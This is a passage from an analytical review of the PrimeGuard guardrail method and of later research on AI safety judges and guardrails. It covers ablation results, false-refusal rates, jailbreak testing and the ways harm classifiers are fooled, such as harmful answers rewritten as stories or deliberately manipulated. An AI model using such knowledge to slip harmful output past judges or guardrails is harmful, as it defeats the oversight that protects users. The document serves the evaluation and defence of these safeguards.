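The clearest result comes from re-evaluating every request. Unsafe answers fall by a third and false refusals by more than half, but helpfulness drops by 0.51 points. That drop is roughly five standard errors if individual ratings again have a standard deviation of about one point. Re-evaluation therefore trades helpfulness for safety, and PrimeGuard avoids this trade-off only by not re-evaluating most ordinary requests.

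Intention-Analysis, which also shows the model the prohibitions for every answer, scored a similar 3.57 on the same model. This supports the paper's idea that keeping the prohibitions away from the main instance protects its helpfulness. It doesn't prove it, because re-evaluation also forces the answer into a dictionary and requires a set opening phrase, and either could make an answer worse. A cleaner test would keep the routing unchanged and add the prohibitions to the main instance's prompt.

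False refusals also drop when every request is re-evaluated, probably because most of them come from harmless requests that the guard instance marked as direct violations, which PrimeGuard normally does not re-evaluate. A developer who cared more about avoiding false refusals than about saving computation could re-evaluate those requests too, while still directly answering requests marked as no violation. The paper does not test this arrangement.

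Another version of PrimeGuard replaced the tailored guidance tip with "Answer in a helpful way." Helpfulness stayed at 4.01, so there is no sign that tailored tips improve this model's answers to ordinary questions. Unsafe answers rose from 48 to 59 and false refusals from 13 to 22. Tailored tips may therefore matter mainly for sensitive requests, where they can suggest a safe way to answer that the model would not otherwise find. The paper doesn't explain whether the fixed tip also replaced the instruction to refuse on the direct-violation route. It probably did not, since telling the model to help with clearly harmful requests would likely produce far more than 59 unsafe answers.

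The fixed rationale replaced the guard instance's assessment of the request with "Adherence to safety guidelines." Unsafe answers rose to 64, and false refusals fell to 8. Manczak and colleagues suggest that more requests were taking the helpful route, which would explain both changes, but they do not confirm this by counting the requests on each route.

Most of these changes are close to the limit of what the tests can detect. For counts this small, the standard error of a difference is roughly the square root of the sum of the two counts. Unsafe answers rose by 16, from 48 to 64, with a standard error of about 11. False refusals rose by nine, from 13 to 22, with a standard error of about six. The true standard errors may be smaller because every version answered the same prompts, but the evidence for the effects of the fixed tip and fixed rationale is still tentative.

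### Removing the worked examples

The in-context examples for routing have a much larger effect on safety. Removing them all while keeping the re-evaluation examples lowers the share of safe responses from 97.24% to 84.32%. Unsafe responses rise from 48 to 273, far more than chance would produce. Helpfulness rises from 4.01 to 4.13, which is consistent with the guard instance letting more requests through, but with only 200 ratings, a difference of 0.12 could easily be noise.

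Keeping only one type of routing example recovers most of the lost safety. The safe-response rate is 93.85% with only direct violations, 94.49% with only potential violations and 95.40% with only harmless requests. Surprisingly, harmless examples do at least as well as examples of what to refuse. Perhaps any example teaches the model how to do the task, and the boundary it illustrates matters less. The test changes both the number and type of examples, so it can't show whether the remaining gap to 97.24% is due to less variety or fewer examples.

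Some of the fall to 84.32% could come from formatting errors. The routing examples also show the guard instance how to write a valid dictionary, so it may fail to do so more often without them, but the paper gives no failure rate for that case. The examples are clearly important, but it is unclear whether they mainly improve the model's judgement or its formatting.

Changing the re-evaluation examples has very little effect. The safe-response rate is 97.42% with only examples where the first assessment is wrong, 96.67% with only examples where it is right, and 96.78% with no examples. The largest change is 0.57 percentage points, or ten answers out of 1,741. Helpfulness stays between 3.98 and 4.04. Manczak and colleagues infer that examples where the first assessment is wrong improve safety and those where it is right improve helpfulness, but the differences are too small to support that.

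### What the tests did not measure

The paper does not test any of these reduced versions with TAP, so it is unknown which part of PrimeGuard protects Mixtral so well under attack. The ablations on Mistral-7B may be a poor guide, because PrimeGuard had no clear advantage over Intention-Analysis on that model.

A more basic omission is routing accuracy, meaning how often the guard instance picks the right route. The final answers measure this only indirectly, because if the guard instance wrongly marks a harmful request as no violation, the main instance may still refuse it because of its own safety training. Unguarded Mistral-7B answers nearly half of safe-eval safely, so PrimeGuard could have made more routing mistakes than its 48 unsafe answers suggest. A table comparing the correct and chosen routes would show these mistakes and help a developer decide whether to improve the policy, the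 examples or the model.

All the tests use single requests, although the paper's notation allows for longer conversations. In a longer conversation, an attacker could spread a harmful goal over several messages that each look harmless, and an innocent user might ask a question that only makes sense in light of earlier messages.

Finally, TAP adapts to the answers it receives, but it was not designed to attack PrimeGuard's routing. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that neither fixed prompts nor generic automated attacks on a small budget, such as TAP, are a sufficient test of a defence. When CAISI staff and British colleagues developed attacks for one particular AI agent, the success rate rose from 11% for the best existing attack to 81% for the best new one. The PrimeGuard paper prints the routing instruction, which would help someone develop attacks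 for that system.

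## What later studies of AI judges and guardrails imply

No independent group appears to have replicated PrimeGuard's results or tried the method on a model from 2025 or 2026. Other researchers have made more use of its rivals. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) uses Self-Reminder and Intention-Analysis as baselines for a new defence. It runs Intention-Analysis on Llama and Qwen models and on GPT-4.1, where it uses a single-prompt version to reduce the cost. PrimeGuard also needs at least two calls per request, but these would be harder to combine into one because the software has to read the verdict before it can choose the next prompt.

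PrimeGuard's published scores depend on AI judges, and its routing depends on a model's ability to apply a written policy to a request. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found weaknesses in both, though they tested other systems.

### Style and the AI judge

Three of PrimeGuard's four authors, Zemour, Lin and Mugunthan, later studied AI judges with Francisco Eiras, also of Dynamo AI. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) started with 100 model answers that human annotators had labelled, half as harmful and half as safe. Another model was told to rewrite each answer as bullet points, as a formal news text and as a story without changing the meaning. When people labelled the rewrites, their labels matched the original ones for at least 99% of the answers in each style. Four open judges built to detect harmful content then graded every version.

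The table compares the original answers with the storytelling versions. The counts are out of 50 harmful and 50 safe answers, and are calculated from the rates in the paper.

| Judge | Harmful answers missed, original | Harmful answers missed, storytelling | Safe answers flagged, original | Safe answers flagged, storytelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 6 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 35 | 5 | 2 |
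| LLaMA Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

For HarmBench's judge, the rate of missed harmful answers rose from 0.12 to 0.36. Storytelling made three of the four judges more lenient, since they missed more harmful answers and raised fewer false alarms, but it made the fourth, LLaMA Guard, slightly stricter. Bullet points made all four a little more accurate. Deliberate manipulation did far more damage, and one judge passed every harmful answer as safe. A smaller test suggests that general-purpose models may be even easier to fool.

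PrimeGuard's prompts require or encourage set phrases such as "Thank you for asking," which change the style of the answers that GPT-4 judges. Manczak and colleagues describe no such requirement for the rival methods' final answers. If a polite opening makes GPT-4 more lenient, the safe-response rates are biased in PrimeGuard's favour.

The evidence for this is indirect. Eiras and colleagues rewrote whole answers, which is a much bigger change than adding a few words at the start. They also did not test GPT-4, the judge in the PrimeGuard experiments.

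A rough calculation shows how much a lenient judge could distort the results. If the judge calls $D$ answers unsafe, misses a share $m$ of the truly unsafe ones and raises no false alarms, the true number of unsafe answers is

$$U = \frac{D}{1-m}$$

With PrimeGuard on Mistral-7B, GPT-4 called 48 of 1,741 answers unsafe. If GPT-4 missed 36% of unsafe answers, as HarmBench's judge did on the stories, the true number would be 75, or 4.3%. If it missed 70%, as ShieldGemma did, the true number would be 160, or 9.2%. Both estimates are well below the 15.6% of answers that GPT-4 called unsafe when the same model used Self-Reminder. Any false alarms among the 48 would lower the estimates.

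PrimeGuard would therefore still lead the simpler baselines even if the judge were very lenient. Anyone with the saved answers could check whether the set phrases affect the grades by deleting them and having GPT-4 grade the remaining text again.

### The wording of the judge's instructions

Manczak and colleagues gave their safety judge one fixed set of instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured how much the wording of a judge's instructions matters. Six models each gave one answer to each of 400 test requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every answer under 12 different prompts.

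All 12 judge prompts defined harm as specific information that someone could act on to do what the request described. The prompts differed in whether they told the judge to break an answer into separate claims or assess it as a whole, and in whether they gave the judge the role of a safety expert or used neutral language. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings.

For DeepSeek V3, the measured share of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. The spread averaged 13.4 percentage points across the six models. Most of it came from surface wording, because even among prompts with the same structure and role, the largest spread for each model averaged 10.8 points.

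No people labelled these answers, so the experiment cannot show which prompt was right. Under all 12 prompts, however, DeepSeek V3 was rated the least safe model and MiniMax M2 the safest, while GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed places from one prompt to another. By analogy, PrimeGuard's lead of 20 points or more over a policy in the system prompt would probably remain if the judge's instructions were reworded.

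A low score under one judge prompt may also rise under another. With one of Zhang's prompts, the judge rated 3.9% of GPT-4.1's answers and 5.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's as harmful. Across all 12 prompts, GPT-4.1's rate never exceeded 5.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's reached 21.9%. PrimeGuard's 3% rate of unsafe answers could stay low or rise sharply under other prompts, and results from one judge prompt are not enough to tell which.

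Copyright requests made up a quarter of the benchmark, and their harmful-answer rate varied by 39.6 points, while no other category's rate varied by more than 5.4. Zhang suggests that people can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of copyrighted text is harmful. PrimeGuard's 15 rules do not mention copyright, so its judge probably evaluated fewer such debatable answers, which is somewhat reassuring.

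The rules on tailored financial advice and unauthorised practice of law could cause similar disputes, so the judge's wording would probably matter more in a bank's own tests than it did in the PrimeGuard experiments.

Zhang recommends that benchmarks publish the exact judge model and prompt, which Manczak and colleagues did. Zhang also suggests reporting the range of scores across several wordings of the prompt, which they did not do. This would take little extra work, because the judge can grade the same saved answers again.

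### Policies that depart from a model's training

PrimeGuard appeals to businesses because it enforces a policy they write themselves. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested whether models apply such policies. They gave ten general-purpose models and three specialised safety judges a written safety policy and a user's request, and asked for a verdict of safe or unsafe. This task is similar to what PrimeGuard's guard instance does, so the study is relevant to routing as well as grading.

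The researchers kept the requests the same and changed the policy. One new policy declared any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. A stricter one declared any mention of a sensitive category unsafe, even in a neutral question such as where to find resources on self-harm. They measured each judge's "steerability" as the share of verdicts that changed:

$$\text{Steer}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f_j(x_i \mid s') \neq f_j(x_i \mid s)\}$$

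Here $f_j(x_i \mid s)$ is judge $j$'s verdict on request $x_i$ under policy $s$, and $s'$ is the new policy. The term in the sum is 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they agree.

On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, although the new policies required changes to more than 15%. Accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points. Deleting the original policy from the prompt changed accuracy by only about two points. The judges seem to have relied on an idea of safety learned in training that happened to match the original policy.

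General difficulty following instructions does not explain this. When the policy called only ball sports unsafe, most judges classified every request correctly. The researchers also kept the two changed policies but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with categories 1 and 2, removing any mention of safety. Steerability more than doubled, though the judges still changed fewer verdicts than they should have.

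PrimeGuard's guard instance could have the same weakness. It may enforce the rules that overlap with ordinary safety training, such as those on malware and fraud, but not the others. GPT-4, the judge, had to apply the same 15 rules, so it could make the same mistakes. If both models classified tailored investment advice as harmless, the guard instance would let the request through, the main instance would give the advice and the judge would rate the answer safe. The safe-response rate would not reveal the failure, and the paper's small human check of the judge would probably have missed it too.

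Some features of PrimeGuard could make it easier to steer than the judges in this study. Alloula and colleagues attribute the judges' rigidity to strong expectations acquired in training, and PrimeGuard's models had fairly loose safety training. Its route names refer to violations of the system's instructions without using the word "safe". Its worked examples might also help, at least for the rules they cover.

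A developer could test all this by reversing one rule and counting how many routes change. Another easy experiment would be to give the routes neutral names, such as A, B and C. These names might help less than in the study, because the guard instance still has to write an assessment that discusses the risk.

### Prompted guards and trained guards

The main alternative to prompting is to train a separate guard model. Lin and Mugunthan, who worked on PrimeGuard, also explored this option. They co-wrote *GuardFormer*, a 2024 workshop paper on pretraining for guardrails that Eiras and colleagues cite.

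Prompting needs no labelled training data, and an operator can rewrite the policy and apply it to the next request. The operator can also add facts that the model does not know. Alloula and colleagues tested this with 194 English requests that contained slang or events from after July 2024. A short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. F1 combines recall, the share of unsafe requests that a judge catches, with precision, the share of its alarms that are correct:

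$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An operator of PrimeGuard could add such an explanation to the policy as soon as a new term appeared. But the same study suggests that a model uses new information mainly where its verdicts aren't already firm, so explaining a new word for a drug is more likely to change the model's verdicts than redefining which drug questions are acceptable.

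Training a guard does not solve this problem and may make it worse. In the ball-sports test, two of the three specialised safety judges did poorly, probably because their training had fixed what counts as unsafe. But trained guards can be very accurate on widely recognised harms. In *Know Thy Judge*, WildGuard and LLaMA Guard agreed with the human labels on 93% and 92% of the original answers. A business whose policy resembles a standard list of harms has good reason to choose a trained guard. The case for prompting is stronger when the rules are unusual, provided the business tests those rules directly.

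Trained guards also vary widely in effectiveness. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) compares six open guardrails with self-reflection, in which a model reflects on its own output as it answers. On the test where the unguarded model did worst, it broke the safety rules 34.85% of the time. ShieldGemma did not reduce this figure, LlamaGuard reduced it to 11.21%, and NemoGuard reduced it to 9.39%. Self-reflection with N=1, apparently a single round, reduced it to 9.09%.

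NemoGuard did better than self-reflection at this setting on four of the six safety tests. The paper reports that self-reflection does better than the guardrails when it has enough extra computation. Like PrimeGuard, self-reflection uses more computing time, instead of training, to improve safety.

This result somewhat supports the idea that a model can check itself without becoming less capable. With N=1, the model's score on a set of math problems stayed at 93%, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 62.85% to 62.79%. But these tests are poor measures of false refusals and of how useful open-ended answers are, so the guardrail tax could persist in either.

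*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia et al., 2024) tested 18 defences on a wide range of malicious and harmless prompts. The defences' performance varied significantly with the style of jailbreak. Simple baselines could compete with many of the most advanced methods on attacks unlike those the methods were designed for. PrimeGuard's low attack success rate on Mixtral was measured with a single automated attack, so it may not hold for other attacks. Any new test should include simple baselines, such as a policy in the system prompt.

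Some recent guardrails use the protected model without asking it to write a verdict. *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, 2026) describes one that needs no training and works from a model's hidden activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. *PGuard* (2026) presents another guardrail that draws on the protected model and compares it with 12 others, not including PrimeGuard. Eight of the 12 run a separate safety model, and four take their signals from the protected model. Reading internal signals could avoid the extra computation of generating an assessment and the risk of malformed output, but it requires access to the model's internals. PrimeGuard only needs to send prompts, so it can also work with a model that a business rents through an online service.

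Comparing PrimeGuard with such guards would require more than the usual benchmark. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, worked with Nvidia, which makes guard models, to rank guards by their average F1 on three datasets. The comparison includes two general-purpose models given a classification prompt as an exploratory baseline. Such a test could measure how often the guard instance's verdict is correct, but not whether the guidance tip improves the answer.

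PrimeGuard's potential-violation route also does not clearly fit a test that accepts only "safe" or "unsafe". *PGuard* had the same problem with Qwen3Guard, a trained guard with a "Controversial" label, and counted that label as unsafe. Under the same rule, every harmless request that PrimeGuard's guard instance sent for re-evaluation would count as a false alarm, even if the user then received a full and helpful answer.
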